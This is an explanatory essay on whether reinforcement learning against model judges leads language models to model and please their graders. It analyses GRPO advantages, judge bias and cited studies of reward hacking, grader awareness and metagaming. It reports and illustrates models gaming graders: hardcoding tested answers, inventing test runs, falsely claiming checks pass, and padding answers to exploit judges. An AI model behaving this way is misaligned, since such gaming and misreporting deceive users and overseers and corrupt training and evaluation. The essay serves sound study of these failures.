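# Does training against model judges reward modeling the grader?

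## Judges, verifiers and what it means to model a grader

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. Developers then train them further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result and assign the score. For most other work no such program exists, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the answer.

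Training against a grader makes a model better at whatever raises the score, which only partly overlaps with what its developers want. The model might learn to do good work. It might also learn to work out what its grader likes and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two look the same in the model's behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The behavior differs when the grader is wrong or absent. There is an obvious reason to suspect model judges of encouraging models to please the grader, since a judge responds to how an answer reads. It is unsettled whether judged scores do more than program checks to make models represent and please their graders, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the same words.

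### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how probable each next word is given the text so far. The policy picks words at random according to those probabilities, so its answers to the same request vary. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation. The policy answers one request several times, and the *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

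GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, compares each answer with the others in its group. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which answer *i* receives an "advantage"

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and the mean and standard deviation run over the scores of the whole group. Suppose four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages come to roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in the top answer, lowers that of the words in the bottom one, and leaves the middle two alone. A clipping rule keeps any single update small. Liu and colleagues drew eight answers per request and ran up to 1,200 steps of this.

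Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If the top answer solved the problem and opened with a compliment, the update reinforces the compliment along with the solution. Training needs many samples to separate the features that raise scores from those that merely appeared alongside them.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Finer scores break such ties. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained score from 0 to 9, and the researchers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so two answers that would both get a 7 still get slightly different scores.

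The arithmetic of training doesn't require the policy to represent a grader. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can reliably take actions that earn reward without internally representing reward. If a policy does end up with a model of its grader, either having one helped it earn reward, or it already had one and training led the policy to use it.

### Where the score comes from

A *verifiable reward* is a score from a program that checks the output. In Lambert's example, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A text-matching rule extracts the final answer, and the program compares it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, which call a function with inputs whose correct results are already known. For example, a Fibonacci function has to return 55 for the input 10. Some set-ups give a reward only if every test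 passes, while others give partial credit.

Many requests to a language model have no single correct answer to check against. Lambert notes that grading an explanation of opportunity cost in economics requires weighing clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Essays, personal advice and choices between two software designs require the same kind of judgment. People can grade such work, but training needs a score for every sampled answer, and people are slow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older solution, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* is trained to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the sampled answers.

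More recently, developers have begun prompting a capable language model to grade responses directly, usually with a *rubric*, the written criteria the judge applies. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric that accompanies a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as engaging language. Other rubrics weight each item and subtract points for common mistakes. Often a language model also writes a new rubric for each request.

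A *judged reward* is a score from a model judge that reads the output, usually with criteria of this kind. Learned reward models also fit this definition, and Liu and colleagues use the term "LLM-judge" for both.

Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. Noise largely averages out over many samples, but bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. *Judge bias* is the systematic part of a judge's score that does not track the quality the designers want. For example, a judge that adds half a point for headings gives answers with headings a small advantage in every group throughout training. Language models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Verifiers have gaps too. A test suite covers only some cases, and the policy's behavior in untested cases does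 not affect the score.

The two sorts of reward are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026), an essay on recent misbehavior by AI agents, uses the term for any training on outcomes, whether or not a program does the scoring. According to a reply to the essay, grading by models against model-written rubrics seems to be standard practice. So when someone attributes a behavior to RLVR, it can be unclear whether a judge was involved.

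### One bug, two graders

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. A user might give it a program that counts the days between two dates and complain that the count is one day too high for periods that span 1900. This happens because the code treats every fourth year as a leap year, but century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The agent has to fix the bug and write a short report on what it did.

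In one training run, hidden tests grade the work. After the agent finishes, a program runs the repaired function on pairs of dates the agent never saw, and gives a reward of 1 if every count is right and 0 otherwise. The report doesn't affect the reward. In another run, a judge reads only the report and uses a rubric to score it from 0 to 9 on whether it identifies the cause, describes the change, explains how the agent checked it and states what remains uncertain. A real judge might well get the code too, but leaving it out here makes the contrast easier to see.

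*Doing the task well* looks the same in both runs. The agent finds the faulty century rule, fixes it, tests the function on a few dates and reports all this accurately. Both graders reward this, and the agent would have worked the same way with a different grader or none.

Suppose the judge gave slightly higher scores to reports that end with a list of "judgment calls", small decisions the user should know about. After enough updates, the agent ends every report with one. This is a *fixed habit*, a learned behavior that earns higher scores from graders and does not change when evidence about the grader changes. Even if the user explains that the reader of today's report detests such lists, the agent still includes one. Tests also instill habits. If the hidden tests in training often included an empty input, the agent may guard against empty inputs in functions that will never receive one.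 Nostalgebraist calls such behaviors "reward-instilled reflexes" and contrasts them with "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to what the model learns about its current situation.

The list of judgment calls comes from a real case. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that a version of Mythos 5 often flagged minor decisions this way in coding work, and Anthropic believes the model's graders encouraged it. But an agent's report cannot show whether such a list is a fixed habit, since the agent would write the same words if it added the list because it expected this particular grader to like it.

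*Grader awareness* means signs, in a model's text or activations, that the model represents an upcoming grade. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text; researchers can partly decode them.) An agent may note in its reasoning that hidden tests will probably run on its code, and still write the same patch it would have written otherwise. Anthropic distinguishes "nominal" awareness, in which the model only notes that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions. The term "exploitative" is slightly misleading, because considering the grader's interpretation is not in itself cheating. Almost all of the awareness Anthropic found was missing from the model's written text.

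In *grader-modeling*, the policy also represents what a grader rewards and adjusts its behavior to match. This can benefit the user. If hidden tests will grade the work, the agent might infer that the tests' author would have included 2100 as well as 1900, and so fix the general rule instead of patching one year. If the judge will grade it, the agent might infer that the rubric asks for a cause, and so move the explanation of the century rule to the top of the report.

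Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as behavior that depends causally on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here means information about the grader that the network carries and that its outputs can depend on. Graders include reward models used in training, scorers used in evaluations and monitors that watch a model in use. They deliberately leave the motive open. A policy might treat approval as an end in itself, or it might want approval so that developers don't interfere with some other goal it has. While a grader is present, both motives produce the same dependence. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. A model could go by the user's apparent satisfaction in casual chat and by the imagined grader in coding jobs that resemble its training.

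Grader-modeling and reward-seeking overlap heavily. A reward-seeking policy always models its grader to some extent, but an agent can also model the grader only to work out what the task requires. Telling the two apart requires a case where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants. Suppose the user asks for a two-line report, and the agent has reason to think the judge scores full-page reports higher. A reward-seeker will write the full page, while an agent that was using the rubric as a guide to good reporting will write two lines.

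*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. One transcript is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, so the paper measures reward-seeking by training opposite beliefs about the grader into two copies of a model and comparing what they do.

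Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define the related term *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. They saw it increase while OpenAI trained its o3 model. An agent that speculates about hidden tests is metagaming if the user never mentioned tests, but not if the instructions announced them. Metagaming and reward-seeking can each occur alone. An agent may speculate about hidden tests and then ignore them in favor of what the user asked for, and an agent whose instructions spell out the grading can seek reward without speculating. Nostalgebraist objects that what lies "outside the scenario" depends on the intentions of whoever wrote the prompt, which the model can only guess at, and that the guessing itself would count as metagaming. This objection has force for borderline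 prompts but matters less for grader-modeling and reward-seeking, whose definitions do not depend on where the scenario ends.

### Why exploits are a separate matter

An *exploit* is an output that scores well although it plainly fails the task. Exploits are different from reward-seeking, as the bug-fix example shows, though discussions of reward often confuse the two. Each kind of behavior below can occur with or without an exploit.

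| | Without an exploit | With an exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed habit | The agent fixes the bug and closes with its usual list of judgment calls | The agent closes every report with "all checks pass", although it ran none and the bug is still there |
| Grader awareness | The agent notes that tests will follow and writes the patch it would have written anyway | The agent notes that a judge will read the report, and the same false closing line appears out of habit |
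| Grader-modeling | The agent expects a test for 2100 and repairs the general rule | The agent expects tests on the user's own examples only, and stores those answers in a table |
| Reward-seeking | The agent writes an accurate page where the user wanted two lines | The agent leaves the bug in place and invents a test run, because it believes the judge pays for evidence of testing |

People tend to overlook the top right cell. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip, a trick it can learn without ever reasoning about the reward process. In an older example, which involves no language, a reinforcement learning agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking because the agent had no awareness of its situation.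 They do expect models with sophisticated, general hacks to be more reward-seeking on average, so a high rate of exploits is a reason to investigate further. But a low rate is weak evidence against reward-seeking, since everything in the left-hand column would pass an audit for cheating.

### The question

Take one starting policy and one set of tasks that both kinds of grader can score, such as bug fixes. Train one copy with a verifier *V* and another with a judge *J*, with the same requests, the same algorithm and the same amount of training. Let *M* stand for the outcome that the trained policy models its grader. Over many repetitions of the experiment, is

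$$P(M \mid J) > P(M \mid V)\,?$$

Whether training against model judges reinforces reward-seeking is a separate question from whether it rewards modeling the grader, and the answers could differ. Training against a judge might reward a policy for representing the grader's tastes without giving it any tendency to put those tastes above the user's.

Holding the task and the policy fixed is the hard part. Developers mostly use verifiers for mathematics and code and judges for writing and conversation, so simply comparing models from the two kinds of training would mix up the effect of the grader with that of the subject matter. But fixing the task limits the comparison to work that a program can check, which excludes the work where judges matter most.

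The two kinds of reward may well lead to different misbehavior, whatever the direction of the inequality. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, Byrnes (2026) expects automatic verifiers to produce "literal genies", which satisfy the check by any means available, and judges to produce "tricksters", which lie where the judge is easy to fool. Byrnes relies on other people's reports of how the models act and sets aside their motives, so both genies and tricksters could be acting out of habit or tracking their graders closely.

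There are three competing answers to whether training against model judges rewards modeling the grader. The first is yes, because a judge's score depends on how a particular reader responds to the work, so a policy benefits from representing that reader. The second is no, because the same few tricks raise a judge's score on almost every task, so a policy can learn them as habits and doesn't need a model of the judge. The third is also no, on the ground that verifiers reward modeling the grader as much or more. On this view, a simple check is easy to guess and worth targeting, while a complex rubric is hard enough to guess that doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well.

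## The case that judged rewards pay for a model of the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score. According to the argument that judges reward modeling the grader, part of that score depends on the judge, whatever the quality of the work. While a policy is still poor at a task, that part hardly matters, because differences in quality affect the score much more. Once nearly all the answers are good, the judge-dependent part determines which of them training reinforces. Better work then adds little to the score, and the policy gains mainly by producing more of what this particular judge scores highly. A policy that represents the judge's preferences could do this across many tasks, including new ones.

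### A score with two parts

Write the judge's score for an answer as

$$J = q + b$$

where $q$ is the quality that the designers want and $b$ is judge bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same decomposition with a third term for random noise. A sound verifier for a problem with one right answer has no second term. Every correct answer gets a 1.

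Suppose a policy has become so good at some kind of problem that all four answers it samples are correct, and equally good. The verifier gives them 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a tie leaves GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, with nothing to reinforce. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is zero here, makes the advantage formally 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. A small floor under the denominator takes care of that, and every advantage comes out as zero. A judge that reads the same four answers might score them like this:

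| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier's score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Advantage | −1.07 | 0 | −0.53 | 1.60 |

The judge's scores have a mean of 8.1 and a standard deviation of 0.187, using the formula in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which averages the squared deviations over all four answers. (Dividing by three instead of four would shrink the advantages by about an eighth.) The verifier's scores don't change the policy, but the judge's scores push it toward the fourth answer and away from the first. Since the four answers are equally good by assumption, this push comes entirely from $b$.

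The push is strong because each score's distance from the mean is divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group from early in training, with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 that reflect real differences in quality, the best answer is 3 points above the mean and gets an advantage of 1.34. The fourth answer in the table is only 0.3 points above its group's mean but gets 1.60. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, calls this effect an "illusory advantage" and describes how the division magnifies the differences between a reward model's nearly identical scores, which the generator then over-optimizes for.

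Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare GRPO with two of its variants. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already argued that the division makes some questions count more than others. Without it, the fourth answer's advantage is 0.3, compared with 3 for the best answer in the early group, so bias still affects the update, but a tenth as much. DAPO discards any group whose standard deviation is zero, which doesn't reduce bias. It would discard the verifier's group of four ones but keep the judge's group, because a judge with finely graded scores almost never gives every answer exactly the same score.

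In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this comparison, training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 mathematics problems. When a program set the reward by checking the final answer, the share of samples with zero advantage, which give no training signal, rose from about 40% to 69% over training. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3% and then slipped. In another run, the only reward came from a judge that read each solution next to a reference solution and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. This run did not lack signal, and accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps. But the answers then got longer and longer because the judge scored long answers higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the judge's scores climbed to the maximum. By the end, the policy was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question. The judge's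 bias had outweighed real differences in quality, as well as breaking ties between equally good answers.

A further run by Tan and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the argument. They used the program to determine which answers were correct and the judge only to rank the correct ones against each other, as in the table. Accuracy rose to 51.3%, whereas the extra training should have been useless or harmful if the judge's preferences among correct answers were pure bias. The judge therefore picked up some real differences in the reasoning that the program could not detect. In practice the scores in such a group reflect both bias and real differences, and the argument depends on the proportion of each.

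### The share of bias grows as answers improve

When quality and bias are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the share of the variation in scores that comes from bias is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(b)}$$

Suppose the judge's bias has a variance of 0.25, which means that it typically moves a score by about half a point.

| Var(*q*) | Typical spread in quality | Share of variance from bias |
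| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 points | 6% |
| 1 | 1 point | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 points | 71% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its bias comes to dominate because the policy's answers become more alike in quality, so a judge that was adequate at the start of training can be unreliable by the end.

This requires quality to even out, which may not happen. An essay can usually be improved, and developers can keep adding harder tasks. The filter that Lambert describes, which keeps only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, also helps maintain variance in quality. But the filter is based on the starting model's performance, so its effect fades as the policy improves. The rise from 40% to 69% in Tan's experiment suggests that many groups do become uniform.

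### Evidence that judges are biased

All of this assumes that a judge's errors are systematic and not merely noise.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven language models as judges on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They changed the surface of each answer but not its content, and compared the scores on a scale from 1 to 10. When the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a note that 87% of earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by about 1.6 points on average. A sentence saying the answer had been carefully revised raised it by about 0.8 points. Oddly, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score on every benchmark.

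The researchers also found a direction in the activations of three of the judges that is associated with biased scoring. Adding it while the judge read a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read a doctored answer returned the score to near normal. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the errors being just noise.

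A policy could gain less from these biases than their sizes suggest. All seven judges marked answers down for unflattering cues, by between 0.36 and 0.94 points on average, but few policies produce answers that mention bad reviews of their work, so training has little to remove. A policy could instead add cues that raise the score. Averaged over the kinds that raised scores at all, these cues gained 0.24 points from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 from GPT-4.1, the least biased judge, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the study covered only seven kinds of cue, chosen in advance from the existing literature. Training tries out far more variations, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, a small but consistent bonus is enough to reinforce a cue.

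Reward models have a different kind of bias, which sometimes favors agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that go along with the user and 64 that correct the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They trace the bias to the people whose preferences the reward models learned. They argue that when a verifier rewards the wrong thing, someone has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may accurately reflect what raters liked.

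Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge to test whether training would find them. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on the sum of an ordinary rubric score and a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They tracked the two parts separately, and in six of eight runs the total score kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. One policy trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The bonus was large, given that the researchers count an answer as successful when its ordinary score exceeds 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that policies can find a planted bias, but it is weaker evidence of how fast they would find a natural one.

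On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116, the one for a fixed layout at step 301 and the one for self-praise at step 478. The order matches how often each feature appeared in successful answers early in training. Successful answers were slightly more likely than others to contain the favored words, and much less likely to contain self-praise. When a favored feature tends to appear in good answers, training early on reinforces it along with the good work. The researchers suspect that in the two runs where the policy never exploited the bonus, the feature was too rare in its answers for training to reinforce it.

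### From bias to a model of the judge

Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the selection argument precise. Take any behavior $g$ that some of a policy's answers show and others do not, and train the policy to maximize a reward $r$, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. If training pushes gently, the behavior's frequency changes by approximately

$$\beta \, \text{Cov}(g, r)$$

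where $\beta$ is the strength of the push and the covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, is positive when the behavior tends to come with high reward. (Under a hard push, rare answers with very high rewards can dominate and even reverse the direction.) In their paper $g$ is agreement with a user's false belief. But the theorem holds for any behavior, so $g$ could equally stand for working out what the judge would like and adjusting the answer to match. Putting in $J = q + b$ gives

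$$\beta \, [\text{Cov}(g, q) + \text{Cov}(g, b)]$$

If the answers are all equally good, the first term is zero. With a sound verifier, the second term is also zero, so training makes grader-modeling neither more nor less common. A judge's reward still includes the second term, which is positive if answers written with the judge in mind gain more from the judge's bias than other answers do.

For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where $p is how often the behavior occurs. Suppose the policy reasons about its judge in 10% of answers, and these score 0.3 points higher on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.027. If the policy reasons about its judge in only one answer in a thousand, the covariance is about 0.0003, and the behavior starts out spreading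 about 90 times more slowly. The initial rate of spread therefore depends heavily on how often the policy reasons about its judge before training begins.

The derivation does not show that a policy must represent the judge to score well. If $g$ instead stands for ending every report with a list of judgment calls, as the coding agent did, the same formula predicts that the list will spread too. The fourth answer in the example may have scored 8.4 because the policy had guessed what the judge would reward, or only because it had a nice closing paragraph. *Physics of RL*, a post that models reward-seeking mathematically, describes the extreme case, a policy that memorizes a table of good actions for every training task. The theorem also treats grader-modeling as something that individual answers contain or lack, which suits reasoning written out in words better than a computation inside the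 network on every answer.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that what judges reward varies from task to task in ways a policy can predict. If it does not vary, a fixed habit is enough. The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how variety could favor reasoning about reward. In it, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill for that kind of task, and both routes improve with use. Reasoning about reward wins out if it starts ahead and the local skill does not catch up too quickly, or if it improves faster. Training on more kinds of task also favors it, as long as it carries over between kinds at least as well as the local skills do.

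The argument is strongest when applied to judges, because a rubric written afresh for each request makes every request a slightly different grading problem. A habit of adding headings raises reward only where the rubric rewards headings, while guessing what the rubric contains is useful everywhere. A policy trained on many thousands of rubrics can practice the second strategy on every one of them. But the toy model rests on strong assumptions. One, which its author calls probably unrealistic, is that skill at the task itself doesn't help the attempts that reason about reward. Nobody had fitted the model to a real training run when it appeared.

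The results from Xu and colleagues are mixed on whether judges' scoring varies enough to reward modeling the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, inserting an academic-looking citation raised scores on medical questions by 0.21 points but lowered them by 0.16 on a test of social reasoning, so a policy would do better to use the trick selectively. But the largest bonus they found, for claiming careful revision, was positive on all nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.41 points on school mathematics to 1.15 on graduate-level science, so a policy could collect it by making the claim every time. A judge's errors may also be hard to predict without access to its activations. Xu and colleagues tried to predict when one of their doctored answers would lose at least a point. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple predictor that used the judge's activations reached 0.82 on benchmarks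 it had not seen, while a language model that read only the text managed about 0.63. However, that model was not trained for the task, whereas a policy gets feedback on every answer.

### Where a model of the grader could come from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy already shows occasionally, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how a policy starts to think about graders. One explanation draws on the idea of *demand characteristics* from psychology. Participants in an experiment often guess its purpose from cues in the setting and, knowingly or not, change their behavior to fit, so the results reflect their guesses.

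According to this account, something similar happens with language models, because the text they learn from describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models, and prompts typical of safety tests. During training, a model may recognize its situation and draw on that knowledge. When writing its report on the date function, the coding agent from the bug-fix example might recall that graders of such reports usually look for an admission of uncertainty, and add one. If the rubric rewards this, the report scores higher, and training reinforces the reasoning along with the report. This works wherever a rubric falls short of what its designers meant. The rubric may reward a proxy such as a confident tone, contain conflicting criteria, or be applied by a judge that cannot distinguish competence from the appearance of it. With a perfect rubric, thinking about the grader would lead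 to the same answer as simply doing the task, so training would not favor thinking about the grader.

The demand-characteristics account requires only that the model know a score exists, not that it want reward. This distinguishes it from *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a goal it already has. If a model learned from a credible source that nobody was evaluating it, its reasoning about graders should fade on the demand-characteristics account, while a schemer might continue as before or suspect a trick.

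Other work supports parts of this. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try early. This agrees with the $p(1-p)$ term above, since a model that has read a lot about graders starts from a higher $p$. There is also evidence that reading about graders can change how a model writes code. Højmark and colleagues instilled their opposite beliefs about the grader by training models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that presented the beliefs as true. In one pair of copies, the first copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. Neither copy saw any of this in its instructions. With gpt-oss-120b,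 an open model from OpenAI that they had not otherwise altered, the two copies' use of comprehensions differed by an average of 33 percentage points in the direction the grader supposedly favored.

The further claim that reinforcement learning amplifies such reasoning fits what OpenAI saw during the training of o3. But a skeptic could say the reasoning is just sophisticated instruction-following, in which the model adjusts to cues as it was trained to. Distinguishing the two would again require a rubric that conflicts with the task, as in the example of the two-line report.

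A bigger difficulty for the case against judges is that the account applies to any grader a model can reason about. A model may have learned as much about unit tests and benchmark answer keys as about rubrics, and the fictional graders in Højmark and colleagues' documents were part of training with verifiable rewards. Training data may still prepare a model better for judges, because there is much more text about what readers like, from book reviews to complaints about wordy chatbots, than about what a particular hidden test file contains. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about the training data and would need an experiment to support it.

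### Tricksters and literal genies

Byrnes's literal genies and tricksters are part of a wider classification, from August 2026, that assigns one kind of misbehavior to each kind of training. In it, imitating human text passes on human vices such as spite and jealousy, and training on human approval produces flattery. Byrnes separates judges from automatic checkers because a judge reads the answer in ordinary language and can roughly tell what the request meant. A judge will therefore usually mark down a solution that satisfies the letter of a task but flouts its obvious purpose, while a program will accept it. Judges fail on long and difficult work, where they lose track of what is going on and a policy can score well by overselling what it did and leaving out the problems. In terms of $J = q + b$, the judge's bias is small on easy tasks and large on hard ones, where it rewards persuasion.

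Persuasion is closer to grader-modeling than getting around a test is, because it works by affecting a reader. That is probably why "trickster" sounds like a claim about what the model is thinking, though Byrnes does not mean it as one. Developers now train the same model on both kinds of reward, so Byrnes also expects it to infer from context which kind of grader it faces and act like a genie or a trickster accordingly. That would be a coarse form of grader-modeling, but it would come from mixing the two kinds of reward rather than from either one alone. It could also be hard to distinguish from two separate habits, one triggered by tasks that look like programming puzzles and the other by tasks that look like reports.

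Several people who replied to Byrnes objected that this divides up a single phenomenon. One said that only imitation is different, because it involves no evaluator. In the other three cases, something stands in for what the designers care about (approval for helpfulness, a passed test for a finished task, a judge's score for quality), and the policy learns to satisfy the stand-in. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Another reply pointed out that human graders at AI companies also score long transcripts against written criteria, so flattery and trickery are both ways of getting past a grader. Byrnes agreed that one could group them together but maintained that the strategies that work on people and those that work on language models overlap only partly.

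The experiments give the critics some support. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that during GRPO training against an error-prone program, the share of answers the program accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. In Tan and colleagues' run with a judge as the only grader, the score also reached its maximum while accuracy dropped to 2.4%. These numbers alone don't distinguish the policy trained against a program from the one trained against a judge.

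A verifier can also have a bias $b$, so the selection argument cannot rest on the claim that only judges have one. It can still rest on how often the bias affects training. A verifier's errors affect training only in groups where it passes some wrong answers or fails some right ones. When it accepts every answer in a group of correct answers, every advantage is zero. A judge with finely graded scores nearly always ranks the answers in such a group, partly according to its bias. A policy trained against a judge therefore has more opportunities to increase its reward by using a model of that bias, though a habit that happens to match the bias may increase its reward just as much.

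## The case that judges instill fixed habits

If the same trick raises a judge's score on every task, a policy that always uses it scores as well as one that infers what the judge rewards. Nostalgebraist argued in August 2026, in the essay on graded episodes, that this is roughly what happens with model judges. Most leading models have verbal tics that users recognize and dislike, and many people suspect that the tics come from judges that give high scores for simple phrases. A test suite is specific to one task, but developers presumably use much the same judge of writing style for many kinds of request. The same phrases then raise the score each time, so a policy can learn to always write them without modeling the grader.

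The argument depends on the judge being easy to satisfy as well as uniform. If a judge kept giving higher scores for persuasion tailored to each reader, a stock phrase would soon score worse than the tailored alternatives. Nostalgebraist admits to guessing about the judges, since Anthropic has not said what its judges are supposed to assess. He also allows that some of the tics may have nothing to do with a judge.

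The essay uses a hypothetical case to show how limited such learning could be. In it, every practice environment for a coding agent has the same security hole, and one command always gets through it. Training reinforces typing the command. On a user's machine, which lacks the hole, the agent still types it at the start of each session, fails, and tries again later. This is annoying, but an agent that knows only this command could never break into an unfamiliar system. Nostalgebraist finds the tics reassuring for the same reason.

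### Changing the evidence

Nostalgebraist's test for telling a habit from the pursuit of reward is to change what the model knows and see whether its behavior changes. Looking for deliberation in the model's written reasoning is less reliable, because a model can do some reasoning without writing it down.

The main evidence is nostalgebraist's report that Claude Fable 5 repeats its habits even after a user complains about them. The model readily agrees that a habit doesn't work on this user and can explain why accurately, including details the user never mentioned, but then does it again. A policy that was trying to impress the user would have switched to something this user finds impressive.

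However, a complaint gives the model information about the user, who is not the grader. Suppose someone writing a rubric believes that people trust an agent that flags its decisions, and so instructs the judge to check for flags, which the judge does without checking anything else. A policy with a perfect model of this judge would keep flagging decisions however much the user objected, because the judge would still reward it. Nostalgebraist makes a similar point in a footnote, arguing that a judge that assessed satisfaction directly would notice an unhappy user, so the real judges must be checking for something else. The tics are therefore good evidence that the policy isn't trying to please the user, but weak evidence that it isn't tracking a judge with a checklist.

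A better test would change what the model believes about the grader without changing what the user wants, as Højmark and colleagues did by training opposite beliefs into two copies of a model. Other evidence suggests that the tics are not completely fixed. Anthropic made three of them rarer in a version of Mythos 5 by suppressing its internal representations of being graded. Nostalgebraist interprets this as the model caring less about the judge rather than finding a new way to please it.

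### What knowing the judge is worth

The argument can be made exact by asking how much reward a policy gains from knowing which judge will score its answer. Let $p_j$ be the share of answers that judge $j$ scores, and $R(a, j)$ the score that judge gives to behavior $a$. The value of knowing the judge is

$$V = \sum_j p_j \max_a R(a,j) \; - \; \max_a \sum_j p_j R(a,j)$$

The first term is the average score of a policy that picks the best behavior for each judge. The second is the average score of the best single behavior. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information.

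Suppose two judges each score half the answers. Judge A gives short answers 0.9 and long ones 0.5, while judge B gives short answers 0.4 and long ones 0.9.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always short | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Always long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Short for A, long for B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best habit is to write long answers, which scores 0.70. Adapting to the judge scores 0.90, so knowing the judge adds 0.20. If judge A also scored long answers higher, giving them 0.9 and short ones 0.5, always writing long answers would score 0.90 and knowing the judge would add nothing. The two judges would still score short answers differently, but the same behavior would be best for both. This is the situation nostalgebraist describes.

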